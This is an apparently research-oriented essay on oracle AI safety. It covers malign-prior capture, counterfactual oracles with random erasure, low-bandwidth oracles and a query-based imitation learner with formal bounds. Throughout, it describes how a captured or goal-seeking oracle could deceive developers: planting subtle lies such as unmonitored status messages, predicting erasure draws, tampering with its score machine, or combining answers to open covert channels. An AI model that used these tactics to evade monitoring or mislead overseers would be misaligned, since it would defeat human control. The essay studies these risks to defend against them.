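Computer security engineers have long distinguished between random faults and deliberate ones. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, calls a machine that suffers random errors "Murphy's computer", and engineers know how to design around such errors. Security engineers face an adversary who tries to make things fail in the worst way at the worst time. *Programming Satan’s Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, gives the name "Satan's computer" to a machine whose answers are "subtly and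 maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". A captured oracle would fit this description almost exactly.

An oracle could answer 10,000 questions for a safety project and get only ten wrong, an accuracy of 99.9%. If ten of the questions lead to irreversible decisions and the errors fall at random, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of those ten answers is wrong. But if simulators choose where the errors fall, all ten can be wrong, since these are the answers they have most reason to influence. The simulators also choose what each false answer contains, whereas a random mistake in a design will often make it fail visibly or in a way that benefits nobody.

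In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano says average performance is good enough when people care very little about any small number of decisions and can retrain the system before its mistakes add up. He aims for a total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, of order ρ*k*√*T* over *T* decisions, where ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause and *k* is the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can train on the results. This target is meaningful only if ρ*k* is small compared with everything at stake.

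A recommendation system for films could meet this condition, because one bad suggestion does almost no harm and the viewer reacts the same evening. A judgment on a training method for a very powerful system does not meet it, because a single decision could put most of what people care about at risk, and Christiano notes that feedback on some decisions arrives only years later.

### A forecast research report

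A developer might ask an oracle to predict the report a research team would write after a month of work on how to monitor a new model. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes nearly the same request, in which people give a predictor a stream of data and ask what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. In the paper's scenario, alien civilizations guess what data the predictor has received, then continue the stream with a message that would let them take over the people's system.

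When an oracle draws a report word by word from a mixture of hypotheses, updating their weights after each word, it is in effect picking one hypothesis in proportion to its weight and copying out its whole report, so the forecast is not a blend of the honest report and the false one. If a malign hypothesis holds 99% of the weight, the developer has a 99% chance of receiving exactly what the simulators wrote.

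Their report can match the honest one for twenty pages, down to the team's usual caveats and favourite experiments, and differ in one recommendation. The honest report would have recommended monitoring every message that copies of the model send each other, but the false one exempts routine status messages to save computing power. The developer builds the system this way, and it works well in every test because no model has yet used the exempted messages to coordinate.

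The oracle would receive evidence of the error only if the team did the month of work and its report was added to the oracle's data. But the developer asked for a forecast to avoid that month of work. If the team starts work after reading the forecast, its report won't be the one the developer asked the oracle to predict, which was the report of a team that had not read the forecast. In either case the malign hypothesis loses no weight, so the simulators can use it again.

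A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* made a similar point about error bounds in general. Malign hypotheses can make false predictions at carefully chosen times, or only about options that people are unlikely to choose. Predictions about options nobody chooses never become data points, so the bounds do not count them.

### A safety verdict

The second request, "is this training method safe?", needs only a one-word answer. If the method is dangerous and the simulators want the developer to use it, they only have to change a single "no" to "yes", and the developer has no reasoning to check for flaws.

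A cautious developer could ask the oracle how likely a method is to be dangerous, and refuse to use it unless that probability is very small. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a patient who has a 10% chance of cancer. If missing the cancer is a loss of 1 and unnecessary treatment is a loss of 0.01, the doctor should treat, although the patient is probably healthy. Similarly, if using a dangerous method is a loss of 1 and delaying a safe one is a loss of 0.001, the developer should wait whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 0.1%. An oracle with 99% of its weight on the malign hypothesis would still report a 1% chance of danger, so the developer would wait despite the lie.

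This precaution makes capture harder, but a 30-bit lead easily defeats it, because the true hypothesis then has only about a billionth of the weight. The threshold would also lead the developer to reject nearly every new training method, because honest researchers are rarely 99.9% sure that one is safe.

The simulators could also give a false "no". The developer would then abandon a safe method, perhaps for one that the simulators prefer, and would never run the experiment that could show the answer was wrong. After a false "yes", the developer might see good behaviour in every test and discover the problem only when it was too late to retrain the system.

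Safety verdicts are particularly hard to correct because they concern things the developer can't observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general result about such questions. In their example, developers train a system to answer questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the training feedback can't depend directly on it. An honest system gives its best estimate of the sunshine, while another gives whatever answer its evaluators would accept. If all the training feedback is correct, both can receive perfect scores.

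The theorem is that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. Friedl and colleagues say that it also applies to systems that are not agents, including Scientist AI. The theorem does not show that dishonest systems are likely, and it does not cover methods that examine a system's internal workings. A malign hypothesis causes the same difficulty inside a predictor, because it gives the same answers as the true hypothesis wherever someone will check.

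### Answers that people can check

A developer can remove much of the risk by asking for answers that come with a formal proof. A proof checker rejects an invalid step whoever wrote it, so simulators can't use the oracle to establish a false theorem. They can only withhold a proof or influence which theorem the developer sees.

An oracle could still mislead researchers with a correct proof by exploiting what the theorem assumes. *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (Paulson, 2022) discusses an attack on a protocol by Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder that works only if an honest participant starts a session with a dishonest one. Needham and Schroeder had assumed that an intruder could intercept, alter and replay messages, but not that the intruder was one of the participants. A valid proof under their assumptions would not have excluded the attack. In the same way, an oracle could supply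 a correct proof about a simplified model of training that leaves out whatever makes the real method dangerous. Researchers also have no agreed formal statement of "this training method is safe" to prove.

Forecasts that resolve quickly offer a different kind of protection. If the oracle says that a model will pass a particular test on Friday, the developer knows by the weekend whether it was right, and a false forecast makes the malign hypothesis lose its weight. But simulators can answer these questions truthfully and lie on others.

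The developer could instead break a safety question into short forecasts. The oracle might list ten experiments that would reveal whether a training method is dangerous and predict their results, and the developer would run all ten. This is a considerable improvement because the decision would rest on the experiments. But if the oracle chooses the experiments, the simulators can propose ten that a dangerous method will pass. The protection is strongest when people design the experiments themselves, but to do that they need to know roughly what could go wrong.

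Some advice can be judged only by following it. No proof or early test can settle whether a strategy for developing AI safely over the next decade is good, and a good strategy and a subtly bad one would both produce a first year without visible problems. Such advice can mislead even if the forecasts behind it are accurate, for instance if they describe a future that a hostile AI already controls. But a developer who refuses all such advice gives up much of the reason for building an oracle.

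### Would a false report look odd?

Experienced researchers might notice something wrong with a false report. If the report recommended giving an AI system unrestricted access to the internet, they would probably ask why. Simulators would have to be subtler than that, which limits what they could achieve in a single answer. The report would also have to cause a failure that leads to an outcome the simulators value, because a careless error might only delay the project.

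The history of security protocols suggests that readers would miss many flaws. Anderson and Needham observe that such protocols may consist of only two to five messages, yet researchers routinely find bugs in well-known ones years after publication. Those bugs were accidental, whereas the simulators could look for the flaw that this team was least likely to notice. A month's research on monitoring would also be far longer than five messages.

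Plausibility is a weak test. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* warns that a description can seem plausible to people while being far from the truth. A real person might even have written the false report. In one version of the sealed-room story, the aliens build physical planets that resemble Earth and use microscopic machines to influence what the person in the room writes. The text would then have a human researcher's style and habits.

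The objection is weaker still when the answer is a computer program. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives "what program should be written and executed next?" as an example of a decision that simulators would want to influence, because they could use it to write themselves into existence. Readers can test such a program, but the simulators can foresee many of the tests.

The readers also could not safely ask the oracle to review its own report, because if the same malign hypothesis still held most of the weight, the simulators would write the review too. An independent team could check the report more reliably, but finding a well-hidden flaw might take as long as the month of research the report was meant to replace.

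## Scoring an oracle only on answers nobody reads

An oracle scored for accuracy can have a reason to influence events even when none of its hypotheses is malign. Suppose a developer asks for the probability that a research team will finish a project on time, and the team sees the forecast. Suppose also that a high forecast encourages the team and a low one discourages it, so that announcing a probability *q* makes the real probability 0.1 + 0.8*q*. The forecast is then accurate only if the oracle announces 50%.

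Suppose also that the oracle's penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If the oracle announces 50%, its average penalty is 0.25. If it announces 100%, the team's real chance rises to 90% and the average penalty falls to 0.1. If it announces 0%, the chance falls to 10% and the average penalty is also 0.1. The oracle therefore does best by giving a false forecast, and it scores equally well whether that forecast helps the team or ruins the project.

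The squared penalty is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards honest forecasts as long as they don't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves, under reasonable assumptions about how events respond to forecasts, that when forecasts do affect the outcome, the best-scoring report is almost never one that stays true once people hear it. To remove the incentive to give such inaccurate reports, Armstrong and O'Rorke designed the counterfactual oracle, which earns a score only for answers that nobody reads.

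### Question, answer, erasure, score

The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer asks a question whose answer will eventually become known.
2. The oracle writes its answer to a sealed store.
3. A random device decides, with a small probability *p*, to keep the store sealed. This is the erasure event.
4. If the erasure event occurs, nobody sees the answer. Once the outcome is known, an automatic program compares the two and gives the oracle its reward.
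5. If it does not occur, the developer reads the answer, and the episode ends immediately with a reward of zero.

The reward is the product of two terms:

reward = *I*ₑ × *R*

Here *R* is an ordinary reward for accuracy, and *I*ₑ is 1 if the erasure event occurs and 0 if it does not. The expected reward is *p* times the oracle's expected accuracy when nobody reads its answer. The oracle cannot change *p*, and an answer's effect on its readers does not change the reward, so the best answer is the one that would be most accurate if it stayed hidden. If the team would have a 40% chance of finishing on time without any forecast, the best answer is 40%.

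For example, with *p* at 1%, the developer might ask the oracle on 1 March to predict the report a team would write if it spent the month researching how to monitor a new model. The oracle stores a twenty-page forecast, and the device draws a number from 1 to 100. If the number isn't 1, the developer reads the forecast that afternoon and the team works on something else. If it is 1, nobody reads the forecast, the team spends March on the research, and a program then scores the forecast against the team's report.

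This gives the developer something that ordinary forecasting lacks, an occasional real report to compare with the forecast.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* objects that the answer describes a world where nobody reads it, and anyone who has read it is not in that world. This matters little for the research report, because the developer wants the work of a team that never saw the forecast. It matters more for the project deadline, because once the team reads that it has a 40% chance of finishing on time, its real chance becomes 42%.

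The paper proposes that an oracle report a set of probabilities instead. The set should contain exactly the probabilities that could result when people adopt some part of it and act on that part. Several sets may qualify, so a fixed rule selects the smallest instead of leaving the choice to the oracle. In the deadline example, the answer would be roughly the interval from 40% to 50%. But the oracle has to estimate how people would react to each possible answer, and a malign hypothesis could supply those estimates too.

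### Sequence prediction and random training episodes

Christiano asked whether the design needed a system that maximises reward, or whether a plain sequence predictor would do. In 2019 Armstrong showed that a predictor was enough. The predictor receives a stream of observations and predicts each one before it arrives. Whenever nobody will see a prediction, a special symbol *e* enters the stream before the next observation. The predictor always predicts the observation that would follow *e*, whether or not *e* then appears.

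If no information leaks out of the sealed store, then for any history *h*, next observation *o*, and pair of possible predictions *q* and *q*′:

P(*o* | *h*, *e*, *q*) = P(*o* | *h*, *e*, *q*′)

The prediction has no effect on what it predicts, so the predictor does not have to search for a self-fulfilling answer. Armstrong also suggested comparing the forecasts made with and without *e*. A large difference would be a warning that reading the forecast could change events considerably.

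Wei Dai restated the idea for machine learning in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019). The system learns from examples that people label without first seeing its outputs, and it continues training while in use. After each answer, a random draw decides whether that episode becomes a training example, and "erasure" means that the episode is selected.

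Christiano had already described nearly the same arrangement in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. He pointed out that if the learner cannot predict the random draw, the cases it trains on cannot differ noticeably from the cases people use. A learner that behaves well on the first kind must therefore behave well on the second. He considered this more protection than most developers would need, and said he would be surprised if researchers ever had to pick training cases with a cryptographically secure random number generator.

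*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasure events occur only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so the developer can read every real answer. But this also removes the random checks on real answers, the part of Armstrong and O'Rorke's design that could expose a malign hypothesis.

### How many lies people would read

Erasure changes how the oracle is scored, but a malign hypothesis can still change what it predicts. Suppose the oracle gives such a hypothesis 99% probability when the developer asks for the report on monitoring. The oracle tries to predict what the team would write if nobody saw the forecast, and it puts 99% probability on the simulators' false report. It gives that report because it expects a good score. The simulators want people to read the report and act on it, and don't care about the score.

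Wei Dai lists malign simulation hypotheses among the problems that counterfactual oracles leave unsolved. An oracle might come to believe that it is probably in a simulation, and that the simulators will change its training signal at a particular moment. It would then give the answer that the altered signal rewards, even on the real Earth.

Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI takes a different approach but has a similar limitation. Its designers train it on a fixed dataset and never reward it for what happens after people use its predictions. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability that such training produces a dangerous predictor, provided that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and training does not concentrate on them. They also assume that the prior and the data are neutral, and do not consider a prior that someone has engineered to steer people towards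 harm. Nobody engineers the universal prior for the simulators, but if the simulation hypotheses have most of the posterior probability, a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will give the answers the simulators choose.

Erasure adds a chance of catching a lie. If the simulators cannot foresee the draw, the program scores each lie with probability *p* and the developer reads it with probability 1 − *p*. On average, the developer reads (1 − *p*)/*p* lies before the program scores one.

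| Chance of erasure | Chance that people read a given lie | Average number of lies read before one is scored | Months of team research per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99 | 1 |
| 10% | 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 50 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 90 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 99 |

If 1% of answers were erased, people would read 99 lies on average before the first one counted against the simulators. A safety project might have only ten decisions it can't reverse. To reduce the chance of reading a given lie to 1%, the team would have to erase 99% of answers and do that work itself, so the oracle would save it almost no work.

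These figures are consistent with Christiano's guarantee, which is about typical behaviour. In the earlier case, an oracle answers 10,000 questions and lies on ten of them. At 1% erasure, the program scores about 100 answers. There is a 90% chance that none of the ten lies is among them, so the developer would probably see a perfect record. Lies are equally rare among the answers that people read, as the guarantee requires, but those few lies concern the decisions that matter most.

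Scoring a lie also may not end the problem. In the earlier example of a 30-bit lead, malign hypotheses that held 99% of the weight each time could survive about four exposed lies. At a 1% erasure rate, people would read about 396 lies before the fourth exposure. The risk of exposure also does little to deter the simulators, because their weight is useful to them only for influencing an answer. They might wait for a better opportunity, but if they expect none, even a 1% chance of success is better than staying honest.

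A developer could erase routine answers rarely and important ones half the time. This would be an improvement, but the team would have to do half the important research by hand, and each lie about an important decision would still have a 50% chance of being read. The developer would also have to avoid repeating a question after erasing its answer. Asking again an hour later would give the simulators another 99% chance of having a lie read, before the team has written anything that could expose the first one. None of this helps when the true answer never becomes known, because the program then cannot score the oracle's answer.

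The arithmetic also holds only if the simulators cannot predict the draw. Ordinary software produces "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value. Simulators who reproduce our world in enough detail could carry out the same calculation, tell the truth whenever the answer was going to be erased, and lie the rest of the time. People would then read the lies, and none of them would be scored. Christiano's secure generator may be excessive for ordinary machine learning, but it might still be too weak against simulators. A physical source of randomness would be safer.

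The rarity of erasure can even help the simulators. A predictor that reasons as though *e* had arrived may treat *e* as evidence. The true hypothesis gave *e* a probability of only 1%, while a hypothesis in which the simulators arrange an erasure at this moment gave it nearly 100%. Conditioning on *e* therefore multiplies the simulators' relative weight by almost 100, increasing their lead by up to 6.6 bits. Hubinger and colleagues describe the same concern for language models: if a user conditions a model on a lucky draw from a random number generator, the model may assign more probability to being in a simulation, because simulators could easily arrange that draw.

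If the device then does not erase the answer, the hypothesis that predicted an erasure loses most of its weight, but by then the developer is reading the false report. An ideal predictor could avoid the extra 6.6 bits by treating the erasure as an outside intervention, which changes what happens next but is not evidence for any hypothesis. It is less clear how to train a system to do this.

### When an accurate forecast is dangerous

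Suppose the oracle has no malign hypotheses. The developer asks what the best report on AI safety will be in ten years, and the oracle correctly predicts that a hostile AI will have taken control by then. That AI knows people once asked for this report, so it writes one that would lead them to build a copy of the AI. The oracle predicts the text correctly. Removing every simulator from the prior would not help, because this report comes from the true hypothesis.

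Hubinger and colleagues observe that this undermines much of the reason for asking. Forecasts of the future are dangerous if hostile AI was likely to arise, and fairly safe but less badly needed if it was unlikely to. Asking for something very impressive makes the problem worse, because the less likely people are to produce a complete solution in a year, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it. The request for one month's ordinary research on monitoring is much safer in this respect.

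A counterfactual oracle has some protection that other forecasting systems lack, because it predicts the world in which the erasure event occurred and nobody reads the forecast. A hostile AI in that world gains nothing for itself by writing a manipulative report, which can only benefit an AI in the world where the device made a different draw and people read the forecast. To help that AI, the writer must give up something in its own world, if only the effort of writing the message and displaying it where the oracle was asked to look.

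Decision theorists study this kind of choice in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A stranger tosses a coin, it lands tails, and he asks you for $100. He truthfully says that if it had landed heads, he would have given you $10,000, but only if he had predicted that you would pay on tails. You keep the $100 if you consider only what can still happen, but you pay if you follow the policy that looked best before the toss.

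An AI that reasons in the first way would not write the message. One that reasons in the second way would weigh the two worlds by their probabilities before the draw. At 1% erasure, the world where people read the forecast is 99 times as probable as the AI's own, so the message is worth writing if the effort it takes is less than 99 times the expected gain. Writing takes a powerful AI very little effort, so the protection depends almost entirely on how the AI makes decisions, which the developer does not control.

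Messages could also travel back from a distant future in stages. Ten years from now, people might read an oracle's one-year forecast written by a hostile AI, and their actions would then affect what an oracle predicts nine years from now. Even if each oracle looked only one year ahead, the chain could eventually reach the present. A fairly simple rule breaks the chain by having everyone stop using oracles after an erasure, for as long as the erased forecast was supposed to cover. The forecast then describes a period in which nobody reads any oracle's answers. Since erasures are rare, users could insure themselves against the interruption.

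Hubinger and colleagues remain pessimistic about this approach for language models. They consider asking a model to predict a world in which people had agreed to ignore its output whenever a random number generator gave a certain result. The model might predict that a deceptive AI had tampered with the generator, and it might also predict that other predictive systems in that world would anticipate its output. Hubinger and colleagues think the user would have to describe a world with no powerful AI systems, which also rules out many useful questions.

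Another precaution is to never read a forecast directly. Suppose the oracle produces a hundred sample messages from the future and a hostile AI wrote ten of them. A program could count how many mention a chip shortage and add random noise to the count. If changing one message can alter the probability of any result by at most 1%, then ten messages can alter it by only about 10%. But the developer gets a noisy number instead of a research report. The precaution also relies on most of the messages being honest. If simulators had 99% of the weight, they would write about 99 of the hundred.

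### Several oracles with separate erasures

Self-fulfilling forecasts can return when two companies each have a counterfactual oracle. Suppose both ask about the project deadline and each uses its own random device. When the first company's answer is erased, the team still sees the second company's. If that answer is 40%, the team's real chance is 42%, so the first oracle learns to forecast 42%. When the second oracle's answer is erased, the team then sees 42%, which raises its real chance to 43.6%, and the second oracle learns to forecast that. The two forecasts keep climbing towards 50%, the self-fulfilling answer the design was supposed to avoid.

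A drift from 40% to 50% may be harmless. But in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein describe two AI companies asking their oracles about semiconductor prices. If a forecast of high prices makes customers stockpile chips, a high forecast and a low forecast could both be stable. Neither company chooses which one the oracles reach, which may depend on where they started and how each responds to the other.

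If two oracles have independent devices that each hide 1% of answers, both answers are hidden together only once in 10,000 questions. A shared device would hide them together 1% of the time. But this is guaranteed only if every developer whose oracle could affect the outcome uses the shared device, including competitors and anyone who keeps an oracle secret.

One company with one oracle can have the same problem. Hudson and Treutlein expect users to slightly reword a question and ask it again when its answer is erased, because they still want to know the answer. What they learn from the second version can affect the outcome that the program uses to score the first.

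Another problem is that if the oracle imagines a world in which it does not exist, people in that world would have a reason to build one. Hudson and Treutlein suggest asking it to imagine that people instead use a much simpler oracle that always gives a fixed set of probabilities. To rule out interactions between oracles completely, the forecast would have to describe a world where nobody can build them. No random draw can produce such a world, so nobody knows how to train for it. Bengio and colleagues also leave open whether their safety result holds when several predictors interact.

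### What training leaves undecided

The reward formula specifies what the designers want the oracle to maximise, but a trained system may aim at something else, because different aims can produce identical answers throughout training. Hudson and Treutlein begin with a system trained on historical records. Its predictions did not affect the events in those records, so the data cannot show whether it should take such effects into account once people read its answers. Training on randomly erased answers is better in this respect because it includes questions whose answers would have influenced people if they had read them.

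In the discussion under Wei Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that an oracle scored only on unread answers could still tamper with the physical machine that computes its score. Wei Dai responded by comparing a system that tries to reduce the real difference between its answer and the correct label with one that tries to reduce the number the machine reports. The two behave identically until one of them has a chance to tamper. He then noticed that even the first system might try to change the label. A safe system would have to make its answer as accurate as possible while ignoring any influence it had on the label, which he called a rather unnatural kind of agent.

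The design also assumes that the oracle cares only about its reward in the current episode. An oracle that cared about later episodes could put a persuasive request for freedom in every answer. It would score badly on the answers nobody read, but somebody would soon read one of the others. Whether training produces such an oracle depends partly on the method. One participant in the same discussion imagined an algorithm that scrambles a model completely after each failure and leaves it unchanged after each success. Over a long period, this would favour models that secure their own future successes. Ordinary gradient descent lacks this tendency because it adjusts a model to reduce its loss on the current episode. Another participant replied that gradient descent might still produce far-sighted systems if they are simpler or easier to find.

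An oracle with aims of its own would face the same odds as the simulators. If it cannot tell in advance which answers the program will score, each false answer has a 99% chance of reaching a reader and a 1% chance of leading to a correction. People would therefore read the same number of lies whether the lies came from a hypothesis in the prior or from an aim the system acquired in training.

### Choosing from a short list

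The other design in Armstrong and O'Rorke's paper, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks its answer from a short list prepared by people instead of writing free text. The developer reads every answer and can reward the oracle according to what happens next, because choosing among a few fixed options gives it little chance to persuade anyone.

Restricting the oracle to a list of options can protect against capture in a way that erasure cannot. Before asking, the developer examines each option and removes any that would be unacceptable if the oracle picked it. The worst possible result is then the worst option left on the list, whichever hypothesis controls the prediction and however much weight it has. This protection requires only that the developer has judged the options correctly and that the oracle has no other way to send information, such as varying how long it takes to reply.

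For example, the research team might prepare four designs for monitoring a new model and decide that all of them are acceptable. An honest oracle would pick the best design, but a captured one could pick the worst. The developer's loss would then be the difference in quality between that design and the one the team would have chosen on its own.

A short list is not enough without this examination, because even a one-word "yes" about the safety of a training method could lead to a catastrophe if it were false. The developer could use the low-bandwidth design here only if the consequences of a false "yes" would be tolerable, and in that case the question would matter much less.

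The oracle's influence also grows with the number of questions. A choice among *n* options carries log₂ *n* bits, so the answers to *m* such questions carry *m* log₂ *n* bits. Ten questions with four options each give the oracle 20 bits, or 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers. A thousand yes-or-no questions give it 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of ordinary text or code.

A developer who has checked each option separately has not checked every combination. In answer to one question, the oracle might choose to exempt routine status messages from monitoring, which seems tolerable because the messages have a fixed format. In answer to another, it might choose to let each copy of the model decide how to format its status messages. Together, the two choices let the copies communicate unmonitored. To keep the original guarantee, the developer has to examine all the combinations or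 ensure that the decisions do not affect one another.

Armstrong and O'Rorke discuss a related case in which people ask one oracle for the first five bits of a ten-bit answer and another for the rest. If people can't check the first half before they ask for the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore recommend questions that people can divide into parts and verify one part at a time. Two oracles with the same malign hypothesis would not need to cooperate, since the same simulators would write both halves.

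Restricting the oracle to choosing from a list makes it much less useful. A twenty-page report might contain 60,000 characters, or 480,000 bits at eight bits each, while a choice among four designs contains two bits. The list also includes only ideas that people have already had, so the oracle can't suggest a better way of monitoring that nobody has considered. It could still help the team decide which of eight harmless experiments to run first. That answer contains three bits, and if the simulators control it, the team at worst starts with the least informative experiment.

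## An imitation learner that asks the human when its models disagree

A counterfactual oracle checks its answers at random, so most checks go to questions on which its hypotheses already agree. A predictor that compares its own hypotheses could instead ask a person when those hypotheses disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that does this and proved limits on how far its behaviour can differ from that of the human it imitates. When Cohen announced a first version in 2021, in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, he presented it as a way to avoid predictions that a malign hypothesis may have corrupted.

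An imitation learner watches a person, the demonstrator, and tries to act as that person would. The actions can be of any size, whether steering a car, answering a client's email or writing the next word of a research report. Forecasting a team's report is therefore imitation, with the team as the demonstrator.

Earlier guarantees for imitation learners relied on the world restarting after every attempt. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who deals with clients by email. Nobody can restart a relationship with a client, and no simulation would cover everything that clients might need. A safety project deciding whether to use a new training method is in a similar position. The new learner gets no restarts and no separate training phase. It starts with only a prior over possible demonstrators and learns while it acts.

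### From models of the human to an action

The learner has a list of models of the human demonstrator. Each model assigns a probability to every action in every situation and starts with a prior weight. The list can be countably infinite, so it can include every computable way of choosing actions, with less weight on longer programs. When the learner makes a query, the demonstrator chooses the action, and the learner uses that choice to update the weights by Bayes' rule. The learner's own actions give no information about the demonstrator, so they don't change the weights.

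Before each action, the learner ranks the models by weight and keeps only a top set. The designer fixes a number α between 0 and 1, and the model in place *n* belongs to the top set if

weight of model *n* ≥ α × (combined weight of models 1 to *n*)

The *n*th-ranked model has at most 1/*n* of the combined weight of the first *n* models, so the top set has at most 1/α members. The top set includes more unlikely models when α is smaller.

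For each action, the learner then takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to it. These minimum probabilities add up to 1 only if the models agree exactly. Otherwise some probability is left over, and the learner spends it on a query:

query probability θ = 1 − (sum of the minimum probabilities)

Suppose there are two possible actions, A and B, and three models with posterior weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

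| Model | Weight | Share of the weight down to this rank | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Minimum with α = 0.05** | | | **0.1** | **0.1** |
| **Minimum with α = 0.2** | | | **0.8** | **0.1** |

With α at 0.05, all three models are in the top set. The learner picks A and B with probability 0.1 each, and queries the human with the remaining probability of 0.8. With α at 0.2, the third model drops out because its share is only 0.1. The other two nearly agree, so the query probability falls to 0.1. In either case, an ordinary Bayesian mixture would choose A 79% of the time and never query the human.

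The lower query rate is an advantage if one of the first two models is true. If the third is true, the demonstrator would choose A only 10% of the time, while the learner with α at 0.2 chooses it on its own 80% of the time. Queries lead to A another 1% of the time, so A happens about eight times as often as it should. On average the learner takes A eight times before its first query. If the demonstrator then chooses B, the third model rises from 10% to 43% of the weight and returns to the top set. This correction comes too late if A is an irreversible decision, though it is soon enough if A is just an awkward choice of words.

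It would be worse if the first two models agreed completely, because the query probability would then be zero and the learner would never receive the observation that could bring the true model back.

### What a malign model can still do

While the true model is in the top set, the minimum for an action can't exceed the true model's probability for it. The learner's own probability of choosing an action is therefore never higher than the demonstrator's. A query adds some more, because the demonstrator may choose the same action when asked. Writing π for the demonstrator's probability of an action, the total is at most

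π + θπ = (1 + θ)π

In the table, if the third model is true and α is 0.05, the learner picks A itself with probability 0.1. It queries the demonstrator with probability 0.8, and the demonstrator then picks A with probability 0.1. The total probability of A is 0.18, which is 1.8 times the demonstrator's 0.1.

This changes what simulators can do with a large share of the weight. Suppose a malign model has 99% of the weight and the true model has 1%, and the learner is writing the report on monitoring from the earlier example. The two models make the same predictions until the recommendation, so the learner writes everything before it without asking the human. The real team has a 99% chance of recommending monitoring for every message and a 1% chance of exempting routine status messages. The malign model assigns the exemption a probability of 100%, so an ordinary mixture would write it about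 99% of the time.

With α at 0.001, the true model's 1% of the weight is enough to keep it in the top set. The minimum probability across that set is zero for full monitoring and 1% for the exemption, so the learner asks the team 99% of the time. The total probability that the exemption ends up in the report is 1.99%. The team would almost certainly answer the query with full monitoring, which eliminates the malign model because it assigned that answer zero probability. Unlike a counterfactual oracle's occasional check, the query comes before anyone acts on the disputed recommendation, although the team may have to do its month of research to answer it.

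The malign model has still nearly doubled the probability of a bad recommendation, from 1% to 1.99%, by assigning a low probability to the good one. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen described how a malign model that can't get a false prediction through can lower the probability of an action its agents dislike, which makes another action the demonstrator might take slightly more likely.

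A patient attacker could make this harder to detect. Suppose the demonstrator is equally likely to choose A or B, and an accurate model predicts this, while a malign model gives A 40% and B 60%. The lower of the two models' probabilities is 40% for A and 50% for B, so the learner asks the remaining 10% of the time, and B's total probability rises from 50% to 55%. Each query provides only about 0.03 bits of evidence against the malign model on average. If the two models start with equal weight and α is 0.001, it takes about 340 queries to push the malign model out of the top set, which means about 3,400 steps of slightly biased choices.

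The learner never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, which also makes it useful for restraining a reward-seeking AI. Developers often restrain such an AI by penalising it for departing from a model of human behaviour. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that an ordinary Bayesian model of the human gives weak protection in new situations. The model doesn't know enough to rule out simple actions that the human would never take, so it has to give them some probability, and the reward-seeker can look for them. With the minimum rule, an action that the human would never take has a probability of zero as long as the true model is in the top set. According to the paper, no other learner that asks for help under uncertainty has been proved to stay below the demonstrator's probabilities with high probability.

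### The five theorems

All five theorems assume that the true demonstrator is on the learner's list. Let *w* be the prior weight of the true model, *N* the number of possible actions, and θₜ the query probability at step *t*. One quantity appears in four of the theorems:

*s* = *N* α⁻³ (24/*w* + 12)

**Theorem 1** limits the queries. The expected sum of the cubes of the query probabilities, over an infinite run, is at most *s*:

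E[θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ *s*

The query probability must therefore shrink towards zero, but the learner may keep asking forever. If it asked with probability 1/√*t* at step *t*, the cubes of these probabilities would add up to about 2.6, but it would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and never stop asking.

The proof also explains the powers in the formula. A mixture of the *n* highest-ranked models converges to the truth, and so does a mixture of the top *n* − 1. These mixtures differ by only one model, so that model must converge too, but its error can be up to about 1/α times as large as theirs. Squaring the error gives α⁻², and the top set can contain up to 1/α models, which gives the third factor of 1/α. This bounds the squared disagreement for a learner that sees every choice the demonstrator makes. The imitation learner here sees a choice only when it queries the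 demonstrator, which happens with probability θ, and this extra factor of θ turns the squares into cubes.

**Theorem 2** states how likely the true model is to stay in the top set for the whole run:

P(the true model never leaves the top set) ≥ 1 − α/*w*

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, reuse the top set in another design and explain this result with a stock price. The price is 1 divided by the true model's current weight, and on average it never rises. If it had more than a 1% chance of growing a hundredfold, an investor could make money on average by buying the stock and waiting, which is impossible if the price never rises on average. With a prior weight of 0.1, the price starts at 10. The true model can leave the top set only if its weight falls below α. For α = 0.001, the price would have to pass 1,000, a hundredfold rise,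 so the chance that this ever happens is at most 1%. Bengio and colleagues note that the underlying bound is tight, so no general proof can improve it.

**Theorem 3** applies to runs in which the true model never leaves the top set. Let *d*ₜ be the total difference between the probabilities with which the learner picks each action itself and the demonstrator's probabilities. Then

E[*d*₀³ + *d*₁³ + *d*₂³ + …] ≤ *s* / (1 − α/*w*)

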